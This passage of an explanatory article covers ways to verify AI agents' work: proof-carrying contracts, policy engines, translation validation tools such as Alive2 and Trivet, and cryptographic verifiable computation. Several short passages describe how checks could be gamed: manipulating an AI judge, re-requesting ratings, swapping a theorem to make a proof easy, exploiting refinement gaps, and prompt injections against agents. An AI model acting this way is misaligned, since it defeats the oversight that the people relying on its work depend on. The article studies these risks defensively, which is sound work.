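amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit in the ledger.

Across all instructions, the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The order of the steps matters because, if the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the ledger would still show 0 after the agent had authorised 900 euros for the Aurora. The agent could then prove that another 2,000 euros fit the budget, and the family might pay 2,900.

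The Airlock's programmers can prove that their software writes to the ledger first. Their proof doesn't cover the provider, which is another company, so the family has to rely on the provider's commitment to respect its limits or on other evidence that it does. If the provider lets charges run slightly over a limit, the ledger must record the limit plus the allowed overrun.

Hotel bookings depend on outsiders even more. A genuine confirmation shows that the booking service issued it, but the hotel may still give the room away. The parties must decide whether "booked" in the contract means that a confirmation arrived or the hotel is holding the room. The second meaning is more useful to the family, but under it the room is booked only if the hotel honors the confirmation.

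Proofs for every tool call don't keep data confidential if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent sees. The travel contract protects the passport's contents by never showing them to the agent.

Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to write down how they will handle each remaining assumption. They may prove it from more basic conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. This is sensible, but the guarantee is more conditional than the paper's subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break", might suggest, because the hotel and the payment provider can still fail to do their part for the family even though the agent can't break the clauses.

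### The appointed expert

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough for a family, so the contract uses an appointed expert, a procedure that both parties fix when they sign and whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular AI model with a particular prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. A human reviewer could also do this. The Airlock records the first rating and returns it whenever the agent asks again about the same hotel and evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it happens to get a 7.

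A contract could also cover other informal work if an expert judges it. The wholesaler and its contractor could appoint an expert to decide whether the summary of supplier reviews is fair, and release payment only if the expert says it is. But the proof would establish only that the expert called the summary fair, so the wholesaler would still depend on the expert's judgment. Two firms that agree to accept an arbitrator's decision are in a similar position, because the decision settles their dispute even if it is wrong.

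An AI expert can also be manipulated. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an undesirable hotel could write its description to win a high rating. The risk is realistic, given that confident closing language misled the AI judges in Advani's study. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing a proposed expert on borderline and adversarial cases, fixing which evidence it receives, and specifying when new evidence justifies another rating. Without that last rule, an agent that dislikes a rating could submit better photos to get a new one.

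### Whether a policy engine would do

A policy engine is a program that allows or blocks calls according to fixed rules. It seems like a much simpler way to enforce the travel contract because the agent doesn't have to provide proofs.

Ciliberto and colleagues reply that fixed rules tend to forbid too much. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the family within its budget, since three nights cost at most 1,800. But it also forbids spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the other two, which totals 1,900 and is still within budget. They prove a general version of this. Relative to the same models and the same view of the state, any safe rule admits only calls that satisfy the conditions the Airlock asks the agent to prove. If no program can decide those conditions in every case, any rule a program can apply must reject some safe calls.

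The theorem is right, but the example is weak because a better rule would allow the 900-euro night. That rule would add the new amount to the running total and compare the result with 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a policy engine can enforce such a rule. They argue that someone must first derive it from the contract, taking account of fees, hidden information and changes during the call, whereas the Airlock derives the condition automatically. The trip and the cloud budget need only arithmetic and lookups, so a carefully written policy engine could probably handle both. Proofs from the agent have a clearer advantage for clauses that no program can decide in general.

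An agent can also combine the two approaches. If someone has proved that a policy is safe, the agent can run the policy on a call and use that general proof to satisfy the Airlock.

Policy engines have also been measured in use, which proof-carrying contracts so far have not. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for customer-service agents in Lean and proved that their engine allows a call only if the policy does. The agent writes no proofs. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer confirmed this exact exchange. In simulated retail, airline and telecom conversations, five small and medium-sized models without the engine made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the engine, none of the forbidden calls ran. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation (not a statistically significant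 difference) and to 68.9% when they did not.

On a second benchmark, which tests attacks on agents, the engine cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the agents had permission only to read data and many tasks required changes. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%. Attacks that cause harm through the agent's messages to the customer often still worked, because the engine checks only tool calls.

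Sankar and colleagues also tried using Lean to correct calls that the engine had refused. For 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, Lean found a permitted alternative and proved it acceptable, typically within 2 milliseconds. They tested this on recorded conversations, so no agent used the corrections to finish a task. The results suggest that proofs about routine calls can take little computing time.

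Their theorem is narrower than the one on commitment. It establishes that the engine follows the policy, but someone still has to show that following the policy keeps the family within 2,000 euros, which takes effort in any system. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a tool that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, acknowledges that its rival VeriGuard gives a stronger guarantee, but VeriGuard needs a formal contract for each policy.

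### Certificates that record approvals

Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) uses "proof-carrying" more loosely, and its certificate is a structured record of an action. Software creates the record in five steps. It checks whether the action is admissible, opens the record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for human approval if the policy requires it, and adds the outcome. The record also shows where data went, whether the agent used a company or a personal account, and who approved the action.

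One useful field shows whether the reviewer could stop the action before it took effect or the record arrived only afterwards, because systems differ on this. A consumer that saw only the word "approved" could not tell which was the case.

Such a certificate would help the family find out who was responsible if its passport went astray. It might show that a named agency employee approved the email to x@visa.io, but not that the address belonged to the consulate. A careless employee could also approve the call that the Airlock rejects.

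Wang tested whether the system correctly decides to allow each action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. The test replayed 24 scenarios in each of four kinds of agent software, producing 96 traces. The system made the intended decision in 100% of traces, compared with 58.3% for a set of fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. Without the information about destinations and accounts, its accuracy fell to 87.5%. Without the part that protects the records' integrity, the decisions stayed the same, but the records no longer had a stable digital fingerprint.

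The perfect score is weak evidence. The benchmark belongs to the same project as the system, and Wang acknowledges that the result mainly shows that the system's decisions match the categories the benchmark was designed to test. The 96 traces also vary less than 96 separate scenarios would. Every accuracy figure equals a whole number of scenarios out of 24, which suggests that the four replays of each scenario usually succeeded or failed together. Wang withholds the scenarios and the exact rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The comparisons with parts removed are more informative, because they show which fields of the record affect the decisions.

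### Certifying a whole plan

Checking actions one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) give the example of a database that allows each user at most five queries within a certain period. Six queries may each be allowed alone, but together they break the limit. The authors therefore want agents to submit a *trace*, a record of the intended steps with the supporting evidence and approvals. The agent can't certify its own plan, so a separate certifier approves the trace, rejects it or passes it to someone with more authority, and only a certified trace may run.

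Liu Yanglet and colleagues' central theorem is that if the certifier approves only permitted traces, and the system runs only approved traces, then every trace submitted for execution is permitted. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the difficult part is building a certifier that satisfies them. Another theorem covers what the agent actually does, provided that the system halts, undoes the work or calls for help if the agent departs from the plan. The researchers report no experiments and describe the work as a framework, so it is best read as a proposal. Their certificates may contain anything from a human approval to a cryptographic proof, and riskier actions require more evidence.

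Proof-carrying contracts can handle the six queries without access to the whole plan. The parties include a count of recent queries in the state and add a clause limiting it to five. The sixth query would raise the count to six, so the agent can't prove that this query keeps the contract.

Checking the whole plan does have the advantage of foresight. Under the travel contract, the agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first two nights without breaking any clause, leaving only 100 for the third. If no suitable hotel costs 100 euros or less, the agent can never prove the goal. The family then gets its escrow back but may still owe 1,900 euros for two nights of a trip it can't take. A certifier that saw the whole plan could reject it at the start.

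But the agent can't plan the whole trip in advance, because it doesn't yet know the ratings, which rooms are free or whether the consulate will grant the visa. Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore let the certifier approve a long task in stages, before each irreversible step. The family could also solve the problem by adding a contract clause that sets aside money for every night still to be booked, much as the cloud budget does for stopping the jobs.

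## Checking each translation instead of the translator

The wholesaler can use its old invoicing program as the specification for the faster one, so it only has to check whether the new program does what the old one does.

In compiler research, checking the output of each run against the source program is called *translation validation*. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed it as an alternative to proving the compiler correct. Even a minor revision of a verified compiler means redoing the proof, so its developers tend to stop improving it. Translation validation suits AI agents even better than compilers, since an agent follows no fixed translation procedure that anyone could prove correct and may rewrite the same program differently from one run to the next.

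The validator consists of an analyser and a much simpler checker. The analyser compares the two programs and produces either a detailed proof or a scenario in which they behave differently. The checker, which is almost short enough to verify by reading it, then checks the proof. When work passes between organisations, the contractor could run the analyser and the wholesaler only the checker.

Pnueli and colleagues worked with programs that never stop, such as those that control machinery. One of their examples reads a number, counts down from it to 1, and then reads another. The original does each round in one step, while the C translation takes several. In the middle of a round, the C program's variables match nothing in the original. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compare the programs at one chosen point per round, and call the translation correct if everything it does, as observed at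 those points, is something the original could have done. This relation is called *refinement*.

### From the GNU compiler to LLVM

In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, which programmers use for real systems. Program equivalence is another property that no procedure can decide in every case, but a hint about how the two programs correspond makes it much easier to check. Necula's hints are *simulation relations*, which pair points in the old program with points in the new one and list equations that must hold there.

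For example, a loop might calculate g·i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A compiler may replace the multiplication, which used to be slow, with a running value r that starts at 3 and grows by g each round. The simulation relation is that r = g·i + 3 whenever both programs reach the top of the loop. It holds at the start, where i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds in one round, the new program's next value is r + g = g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, which is what the old program calculates next. The relation works like the loop invariant in the four-item array example, except that it connects two programs.

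A compiler or an AI agent could supply this relation as evidence. Necula didn't want to change the compiler, so his validator had to guess the relation. It compared the program before and after each stage of compilation, and he tested it by compiling the GNU compiler itself and the Linux kernel. For the GNU compiler, it failed to resolve between 0.01% and 3.5% of the equations, depending on the optimisation. Some optimisations produced a false alarm in about 10% of functions. Necula also tried an older version of the compiler on programs known to trigger two of its bugs, and the validator flagged both, but one of these alarms came with three false ones in a program of only 100 lines.

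A compiler developer can investigate false alarms by hand, but a consumer that accepts work automatically would reject good code or learn to ignore the alarms.

The best-known validator today is Alive2, which works on LLVM, the compiler framework behind C, Rust and many other languages. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it takes a function before and after optimisation and either proves that the new version refines the old one or shows inputs on which it doesn't. Its designers wanted to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. Lopes, Lee and colleagues made it open source and put it on the web, where LLVM's developers use it (*Alive2*, 2021). Running it on LLVM's own tests uncovered 47 new bugs. It also led to eight corrections to faulty or unclear parts of the manual that defines what LLVM's instructions mean, which the validator had relied on.

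### When a rewrite may change the result

Suppose a function doubles a number x and then halves it, and an optimiser replaces both steps with x. The replacement is correct in ordinary arithmetic but can fail for signed 8-bit numbers, which only run from −128 to 127. If x is 100, doubling it gives 200, which doesn't fit and wraps round to 200 − 256 = −56. The original function then returns half of that, −28, while the optimised one returns 100.

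If overflow wraps round, the replacement fails for every x below −64 or above 63, which is half of the 256 possible inputs. Compilers make replacements like this all the time, and they are often valid. In C, signed overflow is *undefined behaviour*, meaning that the language standard places no restriction on what happens. If the source leaves the overflow at x = 100 undefined, returning 100 is as acceptable as returning −28. The replacement is then valid for every input, because both functions return x from −64 to 63, where nothing overflows.

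LLVM distinguishes two kinds of undefined behaviour. After the immediate kind, such as dividing by zero, a program may do anything at all. The deferred kind produces a special value called *poison*, which spreads to later results that depend on it and becomes dangerous only where the program needs a definite value, for instance to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement case by case. A new function refines an old one if, for every input:

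- where the old function has immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything;
- where the old function returns poison, the new one may return poison or any value, but must not cause immediate undefined behaviour;
- where the old function returns a definite value, the new one must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

If the old function has no undefined behaviour, refinement requires the two functions to be equivalent. Otherwise, the new function can refine the old one without the reverse being true. Replacing x with "double x, then halve it" is invalid if overflow is undefined, because at x = 100 the old function returns 100 and the new one returns poison.

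This definition suits a compiler, which can be assumed not to be malicious. When the new program comes from another organisation, though, someone could exploit the first case. Suppose the wholesaler's old program divides by the number of items in an order and never checks for an empty order. A new program that responds to an empty order by sending the customer list to a competitor is still a refinement of the old one. To prevent this, the wholesaler would need to know that its old program is well defined for every order it might receive, or specify separately what should happen in the other cases.

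### How a solver checks a rewrite, and where it stops

Alive2 turns both functions into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the doubling example with wrap-round, the solver looks for an x that makes (x·2)/2 different from x. It finds one, perhaps 100, which refutes the rewrite. If overflow is undefined, the solver looks for an x that makes them different *and* doesn't overflow when doubled. No such x exists, and once the solver establishes that, the rewrite is proved.

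A program could check a single 8-bit input by trying all 256 values, but two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the solver has to reason about many at once. It translates arithmetic into circuits of yes-or-no values, one per bit, which works well for addition but badly for multiplication and division. The circuits also obscure simple algebraic facts. For example, (x/y)·y is at most x when division rounds down, but Alive2 had not confirmed this for 32-bit unsigned numbers after two hours.

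Liao and colleagues describe two further limits. First, the solver needs a fixed number of bits, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones, and a rewrite that involves several widths needs a separate check for every combination. Second, Alive2 handles a loop by writing out its first few rounds, up to a chosen number, so it will miss an error that appears only in round 1,000 unless it writes out 1,000 rounds. By then the formula is probably too large to solve.

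Like the eBPF verifier in Linux, Alive2 works without a proof from the producer, so when its own analysis fails, it has no proof to check instead.

### A language model writes the proof

Trivet, the tool Liao and colleagues built at the University of Waterloo, has a language model write the difficult parts of a proof and Lean check the result. A program that uses no language model first turns the two functions into a theorem that the new one refines the old one. It then splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise. Where the old function is undefined, refinement requires so little that the program can usually prove the case itself. Where the old function returns a definite value, the program leaves a gap, and the language model has to prove that the new function returns the same value and introduces no undefined behaviour. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model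 gets the error messages and tries again.

Meanwhile, a second process looks for a counterexample. The model only proposes numbers. A fixed template turns them into a proof that refinement fails, and Lean checks that proof by evaluating both functions. The first process to produce a proof that Lean accepts settles the question.

Trivet accepts a proof of refinement only if it has no gaps, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and leaves the theorem and the definitions of both functions unchanged. Without the last condition, the model could replace a hard theorem with an easy one and prove that one instead.

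A proof can cover a loop that runs any number of times, whereas a solver's bounded search checks only up to a limit. In one test, the old function divides n by a, then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q. The new function divides n by a·b. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old function starts from x = 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 divided by 12, rounded down, is also 8. For the proof, the model has to find a quantity that stays the same throughout the loop, here q plus x/b rounded down. It starts as 0 + 8, becomes 1 + 7 after one subtraction, and ends as 8 + 0. Each subtraction adds one to the first part and takes one from the second, so the total stays the same however many times the loop runs.

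Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites based on real LLVM code, half of them valid, with a two-hour limit for each. Trivet settled 147. The times below are medians for the rewrites that each tool settled.

| Rewrites | Alive2 settled | Alive2 time | Trivet settled | Trivet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed width, easy for Alive2 | 15 of 15 | under 1 s | 15 of 15 | 463 s |
| Valid, fixed width, hard for Alive2 | 5 of 15 | 941 s | 15 of 15 | 492 s |
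| Invalid, fixed width | 29 of 30 | 0.1 s | 30 of 30 | 46 s |
| Valid, any width | not supported | – | 30 of 30 | 614 s |
| Invalid, any width | not supported | – | 30 of 30 | 56 s |
| Valid, with a loop | not run | – | 14 of 14 | 1,471–1,742 s |
| Invalid, with a loop | not run | – | 13 of 14 | 88–211 s |

The table slightly overstates Trivet's advantage over Alive2. Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width rewrites because Alive2 handles them poorly, so its failures here don't indicate how often it fails in everyday use. On easy rewrites, Alive2 is hundreds of times faster than Trivet. A sensible consumer would run Alive2 first and ask for a Lean proof only when Alive2 returns no answer.

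Much of Trivet's success comes from the part that doesn't use a language model. Trivet settled 147 rewrites using GPT-5.5, while the same model settled 121 when it had to write whole proofs from scratch.

In the one failure, the old function sums n copies of x in a loop, and the new one returns x·n. They differ only when x is poison and n is 0. The loop then never runs and the old function returns 0, but the new one still multiplies by x and returns poison. The model made five proposals without finding this case, and Trivet reported no verdict. A tool that relied on the model's opinion might well have approved the rewrite.

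Trivet is still far from handling an invoicing program. So far it covers only whole-number instructions, not memory or decimal fractions. The old function may contain one simple loop if the new function has none. All other rewrites must be free of loops and branches.

Within those limits, though, the contractor can send its proof to the wholesaler. As in proof-carrying code, the wholesaler would generate the theorem itself and use Lean to check the proof. It would have to trust the program that generates the theorem, a formal description of LLVM's instructions that Liao and colleagues had to extend for the purpose, and Lean itself.

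### When AI translates whole programs

Proofs are harder to produce when an agent translates a program into another language, because both languages then need a formal description. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in compilation, concludes that any workflow in which a model directly modifies code needs a validation step. In practice, that step is usually testing.

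Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, show that an incorrect translation can pass tests. They had models translate scientific programs from CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's graphics chips, to a more portable system called OpenMP. One program simulates neurons, which can't fire again immediately after firing. A translation left out the line that counts down this waiting time, yet its output matched the original's on three sets of inputs from the program's developers. Kaizen, which generates many more inputs and compares the results, found the error by simulating 1,280 neurons for a single time step.

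One model produced 393 translations of variants of this program. All of them compiled, but each failed to match the original on at least one generated input. The models were small and specially trained, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best current models. But the dropped line would have been just as hard to notice in a better model's translation.

Another approach is to ask a model whether the translation is right. MatchFixAgent (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, *MATCHFIXAGENT*, 2026) has a model compare the two versions in six respects, such as error handling, then write and run tests, and then give a verdict. It gave a verdict for 99.2% of 2,219 pairs of functions, while the older tools, which mostly rely on running tests, did so for 71.6%. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed 72.8% of the time. People examined 145 of the disagreements and sided with MatchFixAgent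 in 60.7% of them.

That is a respectable result for a tool that needs little work to support a new language, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. It is still weak evidence for a wholesaler that wasn't present for the check. A verdict of "not equivalent" may come with a failing test, which is itself a certificate because anyone can rerun it. But a verdict of "equivalent" means only that the tests found no difference and the model judged the two versions equivalent. The wholesaler can rerun the process, but it can't check the conclusion. MatchFixAgent also skips some of the model's analysis when the two versions have a similar enough structure, and a dishonest contractor could exploit this by keeping the structure and changing a number.

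A written explanation is of limited help in checking a translation. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5 whether an optimised program for drawing fractals was equivalent to the original. Both correctly said yes and gave plausible reasons. But Opus wrongly claimed that two variables always have the same values in both programs at the start of each round of the outer loop. The original resets them at the end of a round, while the new program resets them at the start of the next, so between the resets one program can hold 0 where the other holds 5. Sol's argument did not address this difference. The reader had to reconstruct the proof to find these flaws.

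Wang and colleagues then had five models write their arguments in a format that a program can check, stating a claim for each pair of matching fragments. Models could leave steps as explicit assumptions for a solver to check. On 200 pairs of equivalent programs, the checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models used its feedback to revise them. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. The programs were in two small languages invented for the test, but the results suggest that a contractor's agent could often send a checkable argument with its rewrite, at least for short programs.

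### Proving the rules and testing the program

*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines proof and testing. It translates scientific software from Fortran to Python, and turns the choices a language model makes into fixed rules that an ordinary program applies every time. In effect, it goes back to checking the translator, one rule at a time.

One rule concerned rounding. Fortran's ANINT rounds 2.5 to 3, but the obvious Python replacement rounds it to 2 because it sends halves to the nearest even number. The two agree on 1.5 and on every number that isn't exactly halfway, so tests can easily miss the difference. In a widely used program for modelling materials, this difference changed three results from −4 to 4. Better models only partly solve the problem. Across 50 snippets with this kind of rounding, Opus 5.5 made 34.5 mistakes on average, compared with 46.5 for Opus 4.6. Using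 ForTress, a model proved in Lean that the rule was wrong, and then that a repaired version was right.

ForTress has 188 audit records, each covering a rule or part of a rule. For 121 of them, there is a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour, though 41 of these proofs hold only under extra conditions. Whole programs have only been tested. All 17 benchmarks gave results identical to the last bit, which is impressive for more than 100,000 lines of Fortran, but the tests cover only the inputs that Dai and colleagues tried.

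The proofs also assume ideal arithmetic, whereas computers round. Opus 5.5 sometimes translated ANINT as "add 0.5 and round down", which fails for numbers just below 0.5. In ideal arithmetic the sum stays below 1 and correctly rounds down to 0, but on a computer the sum can come out as exactly 1. A proof in ideal arithmetic can't detect this error. Human experts have to check that the formal descriptions match the real languages and that each theorem matches its rule, so an outsider depends on their care as well as on Lean.

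### Old errors and new work

Every method that compares a program with its predecessor treats the predecessor as correct. If the wholesaler's old program charges the wrong tax on exports, a faithful rewrite will charge the same wrong tax. A contractor that corrected the mistake would fail the check.

This happened in the Kaizen study for three of the 16 programs, including the neuron simulation. Some generated inputs made the original program fail its built-in check while the translation passed. A comparison shows only that the two programs differ, so someone has to find out which is wrong. The wholesaler could exempt the export tax from the comparison, but it would then need a separate specification for it.

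New work has no original to compare it with. If the wholesaler orders its first program for forecasting demand, it has no old program that shows what a good forecast is. For the long calculation on the sales data, the wholesaler already has the program it wants, but it can't tell whether the contractor ran it.

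## Proving that a computation was run as stated

If the contractor's agent sends back a forecast of 41,200 orders, the wholesaler has no good way to judge it, because a made-up 38,900 would look just as plausible. Methods of *verifiable computation* let a producer show that the agreed program gave this number on the agreed data.

Proof-carrying code and translation validation need a specification of what the delivered program should do. A claim that a program was run as stated needs only the program and an input, so a producer can make one about any computation, including a language model's answer to a question, where nobody can write down in advance what a right answer looks like. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call this assurance computational integrity, and note that it is not uncommon for people to suspect organisations of running a different program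 from the one they claim.

### A random check of a matrix product

Language models spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, and there is a quick way to check a matrix product. Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977. Suppose a producer multiplies A by B and makes this claim:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     claimed AB = C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                      43 51
```

The bottom right entry should be 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. To find the error without redoing the multiplication, the consumer picks a random vector x and compares Cx with A(Bx). With x = (1, 1):

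- Bx = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Bx) = (11 + 2·15, 3·11 + 4·15) = (41, 93)
- Cx = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The consumer rejects the claim because 93 is not 94. With x = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the column that contains it is multiplied by 0.

A correct product always passes. If each entry of x is chosen at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. Here the check detects the error when x is (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not when it is (0, 0) or (1, 0). Twenty independent checks bring the chance of missing the error below one in a million.

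A single check is more likely to catch an error if its random numbers are drawn from a larger range. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes a version in which all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p. The consumer chooses one random r below p and uses x = (1, r, r², …). For matrices with n rows and n columns, a wrong product passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. In the example above, (1, r) misses the error only if r is 0. With n = 1,000 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability of missing an error is less than one in a million billion.

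Multiplying two such matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, and the check takes about three million. The producer only has to send the product. The consumer must choose x after the producer has fixed its answer, because a producer that knew x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C.

### Checking a long sum

Freivalds' check would be of little use to a consumer of a commercial language model. The consumer would need every matrix involved, including the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training, and providers usually want to keep the weights secret.

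Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain two tools that get around this. A *commitment* reduces a large body of data to a short fingerprint. The producer can't change the data afterwards, but it can *open* the commitment at a chosen point by revealing one value and proving that it matches the fingerprint. The *sumcheck* protocol lets the consumer check a sum of very many terms, such as any entry of a matrix product, in a few short rounds.

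Suppose four regions sold 3, 1, 4 and 2 tonnes, and the producer claims that the total is 10. It labels the regions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and commits to a polynomial that takes the four values at those points, g(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b. Then:

1. The producer sends s(a) = 4 + 2a, which should equal g(a, 0) + g(a, 1). The consumer checks that s(0) + s(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The consumer picks a random number, say 5, and works out s(5) = 14.
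3. The producer sends t(b) = 8 − 2b, which should equal g(5, b). The consumer checks that t(0) + t(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The consumer picks another random number, say 3, and works out t(3) = 2. The producer opens its commitment at g(5, 3), which is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2, and the consumer accepts.

Suppose the producer claims a total of 11. It must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 4 + 3a. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and this one meets the true line only at a = 0. At a = 5 it gives 19 instead of 14, so the producer has to defend a false total in the next round. When the producer finally opens its commitment, the value won't match its last claim unless one of the consumer's random numbers happened to fall where a false line meets a true one. This practically never happens if the consumer picks from a large enough range.

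The consumer needed only one value of g, at a point it chose itself. For a sum of a billion terms, it would still need only one value, after 30 rounds. This works for the same reason as Freivalds' check, which is that two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so they almost always differ at a random point.

A consumer that receives work from another firm's agent may not want to take part in a 30-round exchange. The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the producer generate the "random" numbers itself by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent so far. The producer can't predict a number before it has fixed the message that the number depends on, and anyone can recompute the numbers later. The whole exchange then fits in one file that is sent with the output.

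### Turning rules and programs into polynomials

These checks apply only to polynomials, so someone has to translate the claim first. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives a compact translation for logical statements, in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

- "t equals u" becomes (t − u)².
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, because two numbers that can't be negative add up to 0 only if both are 0.
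- "P or Q" becomes P · Q, because a product is 0 exactly when at least one factor is.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches the order and either the supplier is on an approved list or a manager has signed. Let a be the amount and o the order. Let s be 1 for an approved supplier and m be 1 for a signed invoice, and otherwise 0. The policy becomes

(a − o)² + (s − 1)² · (m − 1)².

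For a signed 500-euro invoice that matches its order but comes from an unapproved supplier, the formula gives 0 + 1 · 0 = 0, so the payment complies. Without the signature, it gives 1. The squares are needed because with (a − o) + (s − 1)(m − 1) instead, a 499-euro invoice for the same order, with neither approval nor signature, would give −1 + 1 = 0 and pass.

This encoding needs some adjustment for many real proof systems, which, like Thaler's version of Freivalds' check, calculate with remainders. Modulo 5, for instance, 1² + 2² is 0 although neither term is. Gabbay works with ordinary whole numbers and fractions, and suggests proof systems designed for integers as one option. Gabbay also describes the published encoding as a version for explanation that an implementer would replace.

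The same three operations can also describe a computation. Gabbay's example is a power, which a program can calculate by repeated multiplication. Here is the record for 2²:

| Row | Base | Exponent | Result | Earlier row used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (ignored) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In every row, either the exponent must be 0 and the result 1, or the row must point to another row with the same base, an exponent one lower, and a result that gives this row's result when multiplied by the base. This rule consists of equalities joined by "and" and "or", so it can be written as a polynomial. A table with only the last row fails, even though 2² is 4, because the row it points to is missing. The certificate therefore has to record how the producer got the answer as well as the answer itself.

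Gabbay proposes that an agent attach such a certificate to each important action. The certificate would include the proof and identify the policy, the compiler version that translated it, the action, any public data, and the approved settings for checking. The Airlock in proof-carrying contracts works similarly, but Gabbay's certificates could also depend on data that the consumer never sees. For example, an agent could prove that a payment stays within its firm's credit limit without revealing the limit.

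Gabbay stresses that the certificate covers only the compiled formula, so the consumer must also trust the compiler. The paper outlines a design and reports no measurements of a working system.

### Short proofs and private data

A proof is *succinct* if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation it concerns. Most systems in use produce a SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Non-interactive" means that the producer sends a single message, as with Fiat–Shamir. The terms "argument" and "knowledge" affect what a consumer can conclude.

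Cryptographers call a proof system an *argument* if convincing proofs of false claims exist but would take an impractical amount of computing power to find. The multiplier that certified the factory's plan gave a stronger guarantee, because no valid multiplier exists for a false optimum. A consumer that accepts a SNARK relies on the underlying cryptography. Many SNARKs use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, but those built on hash functions would probably remain secure.

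"Of knowledge" means that the producer must have data that makes the claim true. A proof that such data merely exists can be uninformative, because some set of weights would make a model answer "41,200" to almost any question. The wholesaler learns something only if the producer has such weights and they match a fingerprint published earlier.

Sumcheck on its own is not *zero-knowledge*, because its messages reveal something about the data. In the example, the consumer can work out from the message 4 + 2a that two of the regions sold 4 tonnes between them and the other two sold 6. Designers can prevent this by mixing in random polynomials, so that the messages look random but the checks still work.

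In 2026, Google's Quantum AI group used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about an efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys without revealing the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm "proved" a better result without a quantum breakthrough, by exploiting bugs in Google's proof software. Google has since fixed the bugs.

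Product names don't reliably indicate whether a proof keeps data secret. Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "ZK" (zero-knowledge) for any succinct proof, including ones that hide nothing.

### Machines that prove their own runs

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, avoids the slow, error-prone work of writing constraints by hand for every program. Cairo, RISC Zero and Jolt are well-known examples.

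A virtual machine has a fixed set of simple instructions, such as "add these two registers" or "jump to this line if the result is 0". Its designers write the constraints for those instructions once. When a program runs, the machine keeps a table like the one for 2². Each row holds the contents of the registers and the position in the program at one step. The constraints require each row to follow from the one before it according to the instruction at that position. A succinct proof that the table satisfies the constraints serves as a receipt for the run, which the consumer can check without seeing the table.

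This suits the wholesaler's forecast well because the wholesaler already has the program and the sales data, so it can compute a fingerprint of each before handing over the job. The contractor returns the forecast with a receipt that includes both fingerprints. If the contractor left out a slow month or replaced the program with a quick estimate, it can't produce a valid receipt for those fingerprints.

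The wholesaler must still trust the constraints, the software that checks the receipt, and the compiler that turned its program into the machine's instructions. Researchers have reduced part of this risk for Cairo by using Lean to verify its algebraic description of a program's execution. If the data comes from somewhere else, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that it's true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up the weather. A suitable system can prove that the program got its report from a particular website, but not that it was raining in New York.

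### Proofs of model inference

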